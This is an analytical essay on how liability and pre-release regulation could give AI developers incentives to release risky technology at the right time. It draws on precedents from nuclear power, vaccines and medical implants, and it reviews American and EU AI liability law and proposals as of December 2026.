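The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is spread over many people, appears late or is hard to trace. If victims of a catastrophe had only a one-in-four chance of winning a case, a liability of 10 would have the same effect on the firm as a certain liability of 2.5. In the running example, the firm would then release immediately at a risk of 20 percent, even if it knew the risk exactly.

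If a firm puts its chance of losing in court at one in four, the court could multiply the award by four, but it would also have to correct for the firm's optimism about the risk. If that firm put the risk at 5 percent, the award would need to be 190, nearly five times the harm.

How likely a firm is to escape liability depends on the catastrophe. If one company's AI system shut down a power grid, investigators could probably identify the company. If someone used AI to help design a virus, investigators might never learn which model the person used, or whether they could have designed the virus without one. Regulation before release has a clear advantage for the second kind of harm, because the regulator doesn't need to trace the harm to a firm.

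#### What each system costs

Liability costs little to administer when accidents are rare, because courts act only after one happens. A regulator has to examine every release, including the great majority that would have been harmless. Administrative cost is the only criterion that clearly favors liability for rare catastrophes.

For the most advanced AI, however, few companies are involved and the stakes are high. In the first example, where a catastrophe would cost $500 billion, testing before release was worth $4.1 billion more to society than releasing immediately, enough to pay for a very thorough review. The delay costs more than the review. In the running example, making a firm test a technology with a 5 percent risk costs society 2.2, more than two periods of the firm's profit, not counting inspectors' pay.

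#### Using both

In the 1983 working version of the article, Shavell concludes that society should directly constrain activities that pose major hazards to health or the environment. That conclusion seems right for catastrophic technology too, because two criteria favor regulation and the firm may not have the better knowledge that usually favors liability.

Regulation need not replace liability. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) assumes that regulators know too little about the risk and that firms sometimes avoid paying for harm they cause. Under these assumptions, either policy can work better than the other, but using both is generally better than using one alone.

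The running example shows why. Suppose the regulator believes that a type of technology has a 20 percent risk, and so requires a test. One firm wrongly believes that its risk is 5 percent. With a liability of 10 alone, it would release immediately, but the rule corrects for its mistake by making it test. Another firm has found a flaw and knows that its risk is 40 percent. The rule alone would let it release after a clean test, leaving society with an expected loss of 0.8. With a liability of 10, the firm acts on what it knows and abandons the product, because it expects to lose 0.2.

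### Controls on AI releases in December 2026

Guerreiro and colleagues contrast Europe, which bans some uses of AI and provides sandboxes for testing others, with the United States, which has relied mostly on liability after harm occurs. By December 2026, the American government also had considerable influence over AI releases.

An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. By its terms, the order doesn't create a licensing requirement. But that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on July 1, and OpenAI limited the initial release of a model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes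 the result as licensing in practice.

Early access lets officials form their own estimate of the risk, which the two-stage policy requires. This access is much less useful if a danger takes more than 30 days to find, or if developers can't tell what result would lead the government to intervene.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer doesn't need permission to release a general-purpose model. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*). This is closer to the second stage of the policy than to the first, because the Commission can remove a model but doesn't decide beforehand how many people may try it.

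For a company that earned Anthropic's third-quarter revenue every quarter, the largest fine would be about $2 billion. That is tiny compared with the harm from a catastrophe, but a firm could be fined for skipping a required test even if no catastrophe happened. In the first example, a firm that was certain its technology was safe would gain $1 billion by releasing it immediately instead of testing it first. If it expected a $2 billion fine for skipping the test, it would run the test even though it thought the test was pointless.

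## What happened when liability was limited for nuclear power, vaccines and medical implants

Congress has limited liability for several products it considered too useful to lose, including nuclear reactors, vaccines and medical implants. Each case gives some evidence on whether lower liability keeps a useful product on the market and how much it reduces safety or compensation.

### Nuclear power

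The American nuclear industry has had limited liability almost from the start. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, a reactor's owner is responsible for all the damages that courts award to the public after an accident. If the accident releases a lot of radiation, the owner must also give up most of its legal defenses, so its liability is close to strict. In return, the law caps the total. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current amounts:

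1. Insurance that the owner must buy for each site pays the first $500 million.
2. The owners of all 95 large reactors share the rest equally, up to about $166 million per reactor.
3. Above a total of about $16.3 billion, the industry owes nothing more, and Congress decides whether to pay victims and where to find the money.

If an accident at one reactor did $100 billion of harm and its owner had no other reactors, the cost would be split as follows.

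| Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|
| The owner's insurer | $0.5 billion |
| The owner | $0.17 billion |
| Owners of the other 94 reactors | $15.6 billion |
| Nobody, unless Congress provides the money | $83.7 billion |

The industry would pay 16 percent of the harm, which satisfies the alignment condition if the industry also keeps 16 percent of the benefit of nuclear power. But its share of the harm falls as accidents get larger, from all of a $10 billion accident to 1.6 percent of a $1 trillion one.

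A cap can still be about right on average, because a firm's decision depends on its total expected payment. If nine accidents in ten cost $1 billion and the tenth costs $100 billion, the industry pays 23 percent of the average harm. That share would be about right for an industry that keeps about a quarter of the benefit. If the tenth accident costs $1 trillion, the industry pays only 2.5 percent. A cap that works well for harms of limited size can therefore be far too low when nobody knows how large the harm could be.

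The owner of the failed reactor has a weaker incentive to prevent accidents than the industry as a whole, because it owes the same $0.17 billion whether the accident happens at its own plant or someone else's. A mutual insurer for AI developers that splits losses equally has the same problem. The reactor owner's insurance premium and the likely loss of its reactor give it more reason to be careful. It also needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to operate.

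#### Whether the cap is a subsidy

Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy, because reactor owners don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents. Supporters reply that it gives victims a secure source of money at little cost to taxpayers.

The size of any subsidy depends on how likely such an accident is. If each reactor has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing $100 billion of harm, the $83.7 billion that nobody has to pay is worth about $84,000 a year per reactor. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it is worth about $8.4 million a year. Even at the higher rate, 95 reactors would have only about one such accident a century, so decades without one can't show which probability is closer to the truth.

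Both figures also assume that an owner without a cap would pay in full. If the owner had only $10 billion, including insurance, victims would get $10 billion under ordinary liability and $16.3 billion under the Act. The supporters' argument is strong in that case, although collecting the full amount would take almost seven years because the law limits each reactor's shared payments to $24.7 million a year. Victims couldn't claim on ordinary insurance policies in the meantime, because those exclude nuclear accidents.

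#### What the nuclear case shows

No American accident has used the shared payments. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, which led to the most claims, cost about $71 million in today's money. The 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan, which involved three reactors, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. A similar American accident would have a liability cap of $47.8 billion, because each reactor's release would draw on the shared payments separately.

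The Congressional Research Service considers the liability limits crucial to the industry's creation, and the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance* credits them with encouraging private investment. The industry still regards them as a condition for building new reactors. This is some evidence that high liability can keep a technology off the market, but there is no group of American reactors without a cap for comparison, and firms that benefit from a cap have good reason to say they need one. The case also can't show whether any reactor opened too early, since a regulator has to approve each one.

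In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) apply the nuclear model to AI. They suggest that a cap on liability could encourage developers to adopt strict safety standards voluntarily, with a federal body certifying those that do. They note that nuclear operators remain liable for harm by outsiders if their own security was inadequate, and argue that AI developers should likewise be responsible for misuse of their systems. But they warn that a cap on liability doesn't limit the harm itself. If AI developers' liability were capped, certification would have to replace much of the lost incentive to take precautions, and it could do so only if the certifier knew which precautions prevent a catastrophe.

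### Vaccines

A vaccine protects the person who receives it and the people that person might otherwise have infected. Suppose a maker earns $5 from a dose, the recipient gains $45 beyond what they pay, and other people gain $50. The external benefit is $95, or 19 times the profit, so the maker's aligned liability is 5 percent of the harm the vaccine causes. Without the gain to other people, it would be 10 percent. Vaccines are the clearest case for reduced liability because many people benefit without buying the product, and the maker can't charge them.

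In the early 1980s, American vaccine makers faced ordinary liability. Many parents sued over injuries they blamed on the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, and several makers stopped selling it. Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which set up a compensation scheme. The HRSA (2025) overview, from the federal health agency that helps run the scheme, lists an adequate supply of vaccines and stable costs among the scheme's purposes.

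#### How the scheme works

The Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026) explains that someone injured by a covered vaccine must claim against the government before suing the maker for more than $1,000. The claim doesn't require proof that the maker was at fault. If the injury is on an official list and appeared within a set time, the scheme presumes that the vaccine caused it. The injured person can sue only after a decision, or after withdrawing a claim that has gone 240 days without one, and even then the law limits what they can sue for.

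Vaccine makers fund the awards through a tax on each dose. According to the American Action Forum's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program*, the tax is $0.75 for each disease the dose prevents, or $2.25 for the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella.

HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026) shows that by August 2026, the scheme had decided 26,670 claims and compensated almost exactly half of them, at a total cost of about $5.6 billion. From 2006 to 2024, it compensated about two people for every million doses distributed. HRSA rounds this to one, but its totals give two. About 60 percent of all awards are settlements in which the government hasn't concluded that the vaccine caused the injury.

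#### Who pays, and for what

The scheme doesn't follow the alignment condition, even though it shields vaccine makers from most lawsuits. It paid out about $3.7 billion in fiscal years 2006 to 2024, or roughly 66 cents for each dose distributed. The tax is at least 75 cents a dose, so it covers the whole cost of compensation rather than 5 percent of it. But makers can pass the tax on in the price, and buyers then pay most of it. In that case, the scheme resembles the fund described earlier, in which the people who benefit from a technology compensate those it injures.

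The tax also gives makers no reason to produce a safer vaccine. If a maker halves the rate of injuries, it still pays $0.75 per disease. The scheme therefore depends on regulators to keep dangerous vaccines off the market. A Pigouvian tax based on each vaccine's injury record would reward safety, but it would be hard to calculate for a new vaccine.

The scheme doesn't automatically cover a new kind of vaccine. The government must first recommend the vaccine for routine use in children or pregnant women, and Congress must approve a tax on it. A maker deciding whether to release a vaccine against a new disease therefore can't be sure that the scheme will cover it. The scheme affects whether makers keep supplying established vaccines more than it affects when they release new ones.

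#### Supply and development after 1986

The scheme now covers 16 types of vaccine, and makers distributed 5.65 billion doses of covered vaccines from 2006 to 2024. The economist Amy Finkelstein studied three policies that made existing vaccines more profitable, including the compensation scheme. She found that these policies were associated with two and a half times as many clinical trials of new vaccines, according to *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019). The other two policies worked by raising demand, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of lower liability.

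The scheme has been slower than Congress intended. A 2014 government study found that claims filed since 1999 had taken an average of five and a half years, partly because of thousands of claims about autism. HRSA now puts the average at two to three years. Delay also weakens the scheme's protection for firms, because some claimants use the 240-day rule to leave and sue instead. Hundreds of people have joined a case against Merck over its Gardasil vaccine, and one lawyer withdrew about 320 claims from the scheme so that his clients could sue.

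A second American scheme, for products used in emergencies such as pandemics, shows how little victims may get when a legislature limits liability. By June 2026, the scheme had decided 8,004 claims and found 149 eligible for compensation, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). That is less than 2 percent, compared with half in the vaccine scheme. Many of the claims may have been weak, so the gap doesn't prove the emergency scheme is unfair.

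A charge per use suits AI harms that are frequent enough to be counted, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, much better than it suits a catastrophe. The vaccine scheme pays out about $200 million a year, so a fund that collected money at that rate would need 500 years to pay for $100 billion of harm.

### Medical implants

The other two cases show what happened after Congress limited liability. The implant case also shows what happened when liability rose unexpectedly.

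In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw implants. Its implants began to break up inside patients, and many lawsuits drove it into bankruptcy in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a plastic used in the implants. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's plastic, and the company's total revenue from the implants was a few thousand dollars.

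DuPont's legal costs were far above what the alignment condition implies. Suppose an implant brings a total of $10,000 in benefits to everyone involved. A supplier that earns five cents from it keeps 1/200,000 of the benefit, so its aligned liability for a $100,000 injury is 50 cents. DuPont never lost any of the 651 lawsuits at trial, but it spent an average of about $61,000 on each, which was enough to make the business not worthwhile.

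DuPont and several other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. In one survey, about 60 percent of suppliers said they were unwilling to supply implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Leaving the implant market cost them almost nothing because it was tiny compared with their other business.

#### Measuring the effect on new implants

Galasso and Luo used this episode to measure how liability affects innovation. They compared American patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants because those had safety problems of their own. The two groups followed similar trends before 1990, but afterwards implant patents fell by 36 percent relative to the others, and the gap grew as more suppliers left.

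Several other results suggest that the loss of suppliers was an important cause:

- Implant patents by American firms fell relative to those by foreign firms, which could buy materials abroad more easily.
- Hospital data showed no significant fall in operations that used implants, so patients hadn't lost interest.
- Suppliers' own patents for the plastics didn't fall, as one would expect if implants were a very small part of their market.

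Applications to sell the riskiest class of implants fell by about half, so the decline affected products close to release as well as early ideas. It also affected valuable inventions, since the number of patents that later inventors cited most fell too.

Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year. With less cautious assumptions, the loss from just four types of implant was $11.9 billion a year. Patients, doctors and hospitals lost $10.6 billion of that, and device makers lost $1.2 billion in gross profit. By those figures, the external benefit was almost nine times the private profit, so the aligned liability for device makers would be about a tenth of the harm. The estimates don't fully count the injuries that the missing implants might have caused, so they can't show that society would have been better off with every one of them.

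#### The 1998 law

In 1998, Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protects suppliers from liability if they don't help design, test or make the implant and their materials aren't defective. Implant makers remain liable. Four or five years later, implant patents had returned to their earlier level relative to other devices. They never rose above it, which suggests that the missing inventions were lost rather than postponed.

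The law may not have caused all of the recovery, because implant makers had also found other suppliers and offered the old ones better protection. Still, it is a good model for dividing liability between firms, because it removed liability from those that earned almost nothing from the product and knew little about its risks, and left it with those that designed the product.

Galasso and Luo expect similar problems in AI and robotics, where large suppliers serve many small firms that would go bankrupt if they caused serious harm. For example, a company that sells a general-purpose AI model to a start-up making surgical robots might stop if injured patients could sue it for everything the start-up couldn't pay. But the argument for the 1998 law doesn't apply to a developer whose own model causes a catastrophe, because that developer, like Vitek, designed the dangerous product and is best placed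 to test it.

### When liability encourages innovation

Other studies have found that more liability can lead to more research. In *Punishing Robots*, Galasso and Luo (2019) explain this with a model in which a firm can replace an old technology with a new one. The effort it puts into research is

(new profit − old profit) + (old risk − new risk) × H,

where each risk is the probability of an injury and H is what an injury costs the firm. Suppose the new technology is more profitable by 0.1. If it is also safer by 0.02, raising H from 1 to 5 increases research from 0.12 to 0.20. If it is riskier by 0.02, the same change reduces research from 0.08 to zero. Liability therefore affects which technologies firms develop, as well as how much they spend.

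The evidence Galasso and Luo review fits this model. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore studied large American manufacturers in the early 1980s and found that firms with higher liability costs did more research, except where those costs were very high. This is only a correlation, and firms that do a lot of research may make riskier products. Galasso and Luo's earlier study has a better comparison. Between 1985 and 2005, some states capped what patients could win from doctors for pain and suffering. Patents for medical devices fell by 15 percent in those states, probably because doctors who faced less liability had less need of devices that prevent mistakes. The caps had no clear effect on the most valuable patents.

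*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), a later study of lawsuits against medical device makers, comes closest to the question of release dates. It followed 45 leading firms from 1995 to 2020. While a firm was defending a large group of lawsuits over one type of device, it was about 40 percent less likely to apply to sell a new device of that type. These lawsuits took about seven years on average. The firm's rivals also introduced fewer new devices of that type. The effect didn't spread to other types of device, and it ended soon after the lawsuits did.

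The firms' patenting didn't slow down, so they seem to have kept inventing while releasing less. They may have held back safer designs because releasing one could help plaintiffs argue that the old design was defective. In that case, liability delays products that would reduce harm. But some of the delay may have been useful, because the devices firms introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones.

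That improvement came after patients had been hurt and had sued. Firms and courts could learn from those injuries, and the firms survived to sell better products. A developer whose first serious failure is a catastrophe would not have the chance to learn from it and sell a better product.

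## Putting the amount into legal rules

A legislature that wants a developer to bear the aligned liability has to decide whether a careful developer owes anything, how much a court should award, and who else should pay.

### Whether fault should matter

As the driving example showed, a negligence rule controls how carefully people act, but not whether they act or how much. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) shows that this applies to businesses too. Under this rule, careful taxi firms don't pay for the injuries they cause to pedestrians, so their fares don't cover the cost of those injuries and people take too many taxis.

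Testing a technology before release is a form of care, while releasing it at all is what Shavell calls activity. This is why a firm that isn't liable for harm once it has run a test will release any technology that passes.

A court could prevent this by treating the release itself as careless if the remaining risk was too high. In the running example (C = 3, D = 40 and an 80 percent test), the court would accept immediate release at prior risks below 11 percent, require a test from 11 to 33 percent, and accept no release above 33 percent. A firm that meets this standard owes nothing, so it makes the choice society wants as long as breaking the standard costs enough.

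If a firm that skips the test owes damages only for catastrophes the test would have caught, an award of 10 is enough to deter it from skipping. At a risk of one in nine, skipping the test gains the firm an expected 8/9 in first-period profit. Its chance of paying damages is 0.8/9, so an award of 10 cancels the gain. The aligned liability is therefore the smallest award that works under this rule, and larger awards work just as well. An award of 40 would make a strictly liable firm shelve good technologies, but it doesn't have that effect here because a careful firm never pays it.

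A good argument for fault-based rules is that the court counts customers' gains when it decides how much care to require, so it can award full damages without discouraging useful releases. But the victims of a careful firm get nothing, and the court has to know the risk, the quality of the test, the benefit and the harm. Suppose the court thinks the risk was 5 percent when the firm knew it was 20 percent. The court would excuse immediate release, so the firm would skip the test, leaving society 3.2 worse off than if the firm had tested. A strictly liable firm that owed 10 would act on what it knew and run the test.

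Unpredictable courts cause a different problem. Suppose the award is 40, and courts find fault with half of the firms that skipped the test and a tenth of those that ran it, whatever the risk. The firm then tests at prior risks from 5 to 56 percent, instead of from 11 to 33 percent. It delays some technologies that society wants immediately and releases others that it should abandon.

The choice of rule matters less when the victims are customers who understand the risk. In Shavell's example of food poisoning, if diners know how risky each restaurant is, restaurants have to be clean to attract them, even without liability. If diners know only the average risk, no restaurant gains by being cleaner than the rest. Strict liability works whatever diners believe, except for harms that money can't compensate for, such as death.

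Few users could tell which of two AI models is more likely to cause a catastrophe, and many of the victims would have no relationship with the developer. A legislature can probably estimate a developer's share of the benefit better than a court can work out an unprecedented risk after the fact. Both points favor strict liability for catastrophes, as long as the award isn't far too high.

#### Whether courts already count the benefit

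American courts may already take external benefits into account. Stein argues in *The Domain of Torts* that courts apply different rules to an accident depending on who benefits from the activity that caused it.

Courts don't weigh a benefit that goes only to the person who created the risk against the harm. In Stein's example, Arnold rents a bouncy house for a party, and it blows onto Victoria's porch and does $2,000 of damage. Such accidents happen about once in 100 parties, so the expected harm is $20, far less than the party is worth to Arnold. He still has to pay if bouncy houses are unusual in the neighborhood, because he then exposed Victoria to a risk she didn't impose on him.

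When the activity also benefits the public, courts hold that the person who caused the accident owes nothing if the benefit exceeds the expected harm and further precautions would cost too much. Stein quotes an 1873 New York case about an exploding boiler, in which the court reasoned that society must have factories and railroads, and that a neighbor receives "compensation for such damage by the general good."

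Most AI developers would fall into the second group, since their customers and others gain from their products. But Stein's distinction is much cruder than the alignment condition. A developer that earns 1 and brings others 0.1 would get the same treatment as one that earns 1 and brings others 9, although for a harm of 40 the first developer's aligned liability is about 36 and the second's is 4. The reasoning in the boiler case also fails for victims who don't share in the general good, such as people in a country where hardly anyone uses the technology.

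### How large the award should be

A firm's expected payment depends on how often courts hold it liable as well as on how much they award. If a court holds the firm liable in only a fraction q of the cases in which it causes harm, the award has to be

L/q.

The table gives the award for the running example, where the aligned liability is 10 and the harm is 40.

| Chance that the firm is held liable | Award | Award as a share of the harm |
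|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 25% |
| 1/2 | 20 | 50% |
| 1/4 | 40 | 100% |
| 1/10 | 100 | 250% |

If the firm has a one in four chance of being held liable, the right award is 40, which is ordinary full compensation. The firm keeps a quarter of the benefit and pays for all of the harm a quarter of the time, so its benefit and its expected payment are reduced in the same proportion. In general, full compensation is right when the chance of being held liable equals the firm's share of the benefit. For a firm that keeps only 2 percent, full compensation would be right only if victims lost 49 cases out of 50.

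According to Stein, economists who study accident law think courts already make both kinds of adjustment, reducing payments that would discourage useful activities and making careless defendants pay more than the harm when enforcement is patchy. In practice, courts have limited room to do this. A court that finds a defendant liable normally has to award the whole loss, so the first two rows of the table would need a new statute. Awards above the harm count as punitive damages, which usually require proof of malice or recklessness.

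#### Problems with a larger award

A larger award is harder to collect. With a one-in-four chance of liability, the firm needs assets of 40 instead of 10 to pay it. If the firm has only 10, its expected liability is 2.5, so it releases immediately at risks up to 33 percent and abandons the technology only above 67 percent. Multiplying the award therefore loses one of the main advantages of the aligned liability, that more firms can afford it.

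The right award also depends on how easily investigators can trace the harm. Suppose courts would hold a developer liable for 80 percent of the power grid failures its product causes, but only 10 percent of the engineered viruses. If each does harm of 40, the awards should be 12.5 for the grid failure and 100 for the virus, so that the developer's expected liability is 10 in both cases. A uniform award of 40 would make its expected liability 32 for a grid failure and 4 for a virus. The right threshold for abandoning either product is a risk of 33 percent, but the developer would abandon grid products at risks above 14 percent and biology products only above 56 percent.

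The firm can also reduce its chance of being held liable, for instance by keeping poor records. In the running example, a firm whose technology has a 20 percent risk expects a profit of 0.4 from testing it first. If the award is 40 and poor records cut the chance of liability from a quarter to an eighth, the expected profit rises to 0.6. A law that relies on large awards therefore needs rules on keeping evidence.

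### Who should pay

An AI system's behavior depends on the company that developed it, the business that deployed it and the person who used it.

The alignment condition suggests dividing liability among the developer, the businesses that deploy the technology and their users so that each group pays for the same share of the harm as it receives of the benefit. If a safe technology is worth 1 to the developer, 1 to the businesses and 2 to the users, the developer and the businesses would each pay for a quarter of the harm, and the users would pay for half.

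| | Benefit per period | Share of a harm of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1 | 10 |
| Deployers | 1 | 10 |
| Users | 2 | 20 |

Each group would then want release at the best time for society, and the victims would receive the full 40. But victims can't sue millions of users for a few dollars each, so that money would have to come from something like the public fund described earlier.

This division suits decisions about release better than decisions about precautions. If a user orders an AI agent to rob a bank, the user could have prevented the harm simply by not giving the order, and should pay for all of it if possible.

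Many laws instead use joint and several liability, which lets victims collect the whole award from any responsible party. That party can ask the others to contribute. This protects victims when some defendants are bankrupt, but it increases what a rich developer expects to pay. Suppose the developer's own share is 10, but half the time nobody else can pay and it owes the full 40. Its expected liability is 25. If the risk is 20 percent, the developer would expect to lose 0.2 by testing the technology and releasing it after a clean result, so it would shelve a technology that society wants.

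A developer can try to shift its liability to business customers through contracts in which they promise to cover its legal costs. Large customers will ask for a lower price in return, so the developer still pays for much of the risk. Small customers may not understand what they are promising and would go bankrupt long before they covered a catastrophe.

#### When nobody can tell who caused the harm

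Dividing a loss between several firms can weaken the incentives of each. Suppose a model from one of two developers helped someone design a virus, but investigators can't tell which developer's model it was. If the developers split the aligned liability of 10, each expects to pay only 5 for a catastrophe it causes. In the running example, each would then release immediately at risks up to 20 percent instead of 11 percent.

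Cooter and Porat (2005), in *Total Liability for Excessive Harm*, propose a rule for cases in which a court can measure the total harm but not each party's contribution. Each party would pay for all the harm above the best achievable total, including harm the others caused.

They give the example of five factories on a river. Two emit 150 units of pollution each and three emit 100 each, for a total of 600. The environmental agency decides the best total is 500. Under the proposed rule, if the factories change nothing, each one owes damages for the full excess of 100 units. A factory that cuts its pollution by one unit saves the damages for that whole unit, whereas it would save only a fifth of them if the factories split the damages equally. The factories therefore reduce their total to 500 and owe nothing.

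Another of their examples shows how this differs from negligence. A factory causes harm of 150. It can reduce the harm by 30 with precautions that cost 15, and by another 20 by producing less, which would lower its profit by 10.

| Rule | Harm | What the factory pays |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | 120 | 15 for precautions |
| Strict liability | 100 | 25 for precautions and lost profit, and 100 in damages |
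| Liability for harm above 100 | 100 | 25 for precautions and lost profit |

Negligence leaves too much harm because the court checks the factory's precautions but not its output. Liability for excessive harm achieves the same result as strict liability and spares the factory the large payment, but the victims bear the remaining 100 themselves.

Cooter and Porat consider the rule practical if a court can verify the total harm, someone can calculate the best achievable total, and there aren't too many parties. Some everyday AI harms might qualify. Suppose fraudsters use models from five developers to imitate people's voices, and victims lose $6 billion a year when the best achievable total is $5 billion. Each developer would owe the full $1 billion difference every year until the losses fell. Calculating the best achievable total would be difficult, because fraudsters change their methods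 and many of them would commit fraud without AI.

The rule fits a catastrophe less well because there is no target to meet. The harm either happens or doesn't. A court could charge each of the two developers the full 10 for the virus, which would correct each one's incentive to reduce its own risk. But a developer would then also pay for catastrophes its rival caused, just because it had a product on the market. If the rival's technology has a 10 percent risk, releasing a perfectly safe product would add an expected liability of 1, equal to a whole period's profit, so some developers would stay out of the market. Requiring developers to keep records that let investigators identify the model responsible would probably do more good.

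### The law in December 2026

A law meets the alignment condition when the share of the harm it covers, multiplied by the chance that a court holds the developer liable, equals the developer's share of the benefit. If the result is larger than that share, the developer releases too late, and if it is smaller, too early.

Suppose a law covers deaths and damaged property but not lost business. Deaths and damaged property made up about 37 percent of the estimated cost of the September 11 attacks. If a technology caused harm with the same breakdown and victims won half the time, its developer would expect to pay for about 19 percent of the harm. That is too much if the developer keeps a tenth of the benefit and too little if it keeps a quarter.

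The table shows how current law and the main proposals do on this test. The entries in the last column hold if the developer keeps a quarter of the benefit and can pay, and if victims usually win when they don't have to prove fault.

| Law or proposal | Harm covered | Must the developer be at fault? | Cap on awards | Release compared with the alignment condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing American law | Mainly injury, death and property damage | Usually | No general cap | Probably too early |
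| AI LEAD Act (Senate, 2025) | Harm from AI systems | Yes | None reported | Depends on how courts judge fault |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Senate, 2026) | Hacking by AI agents | Yes | None reported | Depends on how courts judge fault |
| CLAIM Act (House draft, 2026) | Harm that AI agents do to third parties | No, according to Stanciuc | None reported | Too late if so |
| Illinois SB 3444 | The largest catastrophes | Yes, intent or recklessness | No liability without such fault | Much too early |
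| New York A8833 | Injuries to people who weren't using the AI | No | None reported | Too late |
| Rhode Island H 8052 | Injuries from AI conduct that would be wrongful in a person | No, but the AI's conduct must be | None | Too late for rogue AI, too early for misuse |
| Future of Life Institute model bill | Harm from defective models | Partly | None | Too late |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Injury, and damage to private property and data | No, but the product must be defective | None | Too early if businesses bear most of the loss |

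None of these laws ties the award to the developer's share of the benefit, so any of them could produce about the right expected payment only by luck.

#### Existing American law

People harmed by AI in the United States mostly have to rely on state negligence and product liability law. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing in September that these old principles are flexible enough to apply to AI, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports. He said hacking laws may not be flexible enough, because they often require proof of intent. He urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

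Product liability is less strict for design defects than for manufacturing defects. A manufacturer pays regardless of fault if one heater injures someone because it left the factory with a cracked valve. But if all the heaters share a dangerous design, many states require victims to show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which is close to proving negligence. The danger in an AI model nearly always comes from its design. Courts also disagree about whether software is a product, although in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over Character.AI's chatbot go ahead.

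American courts usually don't compensate people for purely financial losses unless someone also injured them or damaged their property. If an AI system shut down the banks for a week, liability would not cover most of the harm. This rule and the difficulty of proving fault probably make the expected payment for a catastrophe too small.

Fault may become easier to prove as standards develop. On September 29, AI executives signed a White House commitment to safety controls and audits, which President Trump called "morally binding." Courts often treat an industry's practices as evidence of what reasonable care requires, so a victim's lawyer could cite the commitment against a developer that ignored it.

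#### Proposals in Congress

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle whether AI is a product. It would let victims bring federal product liability claims and override state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. But the bill would make developers liable for failing to take reasonable care, as Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) explains, so it would have the usual weaknesses of negligence.

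The AI Agent Accountability Act, the bill from Hawley and Chris Murphy mentioned earlier, covers only hacking. It sets different tests for developers and operators, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and didn't take reasonable precautions. An operator would be liable only if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage. This puts more of the burden on the developer, which makes sense because the developer can test the agent before anyone uses it. The bill also provides for criminal penalties.

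Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Shavell's argument for strict liability is strongest for these victims, since they have no contract with the developer and can't avoid the risk by choosing another product. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible even after taking reasonable care. If so, the draft could also affect whether they release a model at all, but with full awards it would discourage some useful releases.

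Senators have also discussed a duty of care that officials would enforce before any harm occurs. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a plan to let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they are taking reasonable steps. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. If the override covered state liability laws, developers could lose a reason to hold back unsafe models that officials had failed to block.

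#### State bills

States have considered both much weaker and much stronger liability than Congress has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026) would protect developers from liability for "critical harms." These are catastrophes that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of property damage, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through an AI's own criminal conduct. A developer would qualify for protection if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, and if it had published a safety protocol, followed it before release and published a report on the model.

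A developer might owe $900 million for an accident just below the threshold and nothing for one just above it. This is the reverse of what the alignment condition requires. In the running example, a firm that owes nothing releases immediately at any risk. The duty to follow a published protocol would delay release only if the protocol required a delay, and the developer writes the protocol. A developer whose tests had revealed a serious danger might also look reckless if it released anyway, so the bill could reward developers for testing less thoroughly.

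OpenAI backs the bill and Anthropic opposes it, according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). OpenAI argues that this approach reduces the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Gabriel Weil, who proposed the punitive damages for near misses discussed earlier, calls the approach "pretty indefensible," because developers would get almost complete protection in return for a weak requirement. The nuclear and vaccine laws also limit liability, but unlike this bill, they provide money for victims. Experts told Munis that the bill was unlikely to pass.

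New York's *Assembly Bill A8833* (2025) would make developers strictly liable for certain injuries caused by models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. It covers injuries to people who weren't using the model, according to BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025), so it focuses on the victims for whom strict liability matters most. The thresholds exempt small firms that couldn't pay damages, but they would also exclude a dangerous model that was cheap to train.

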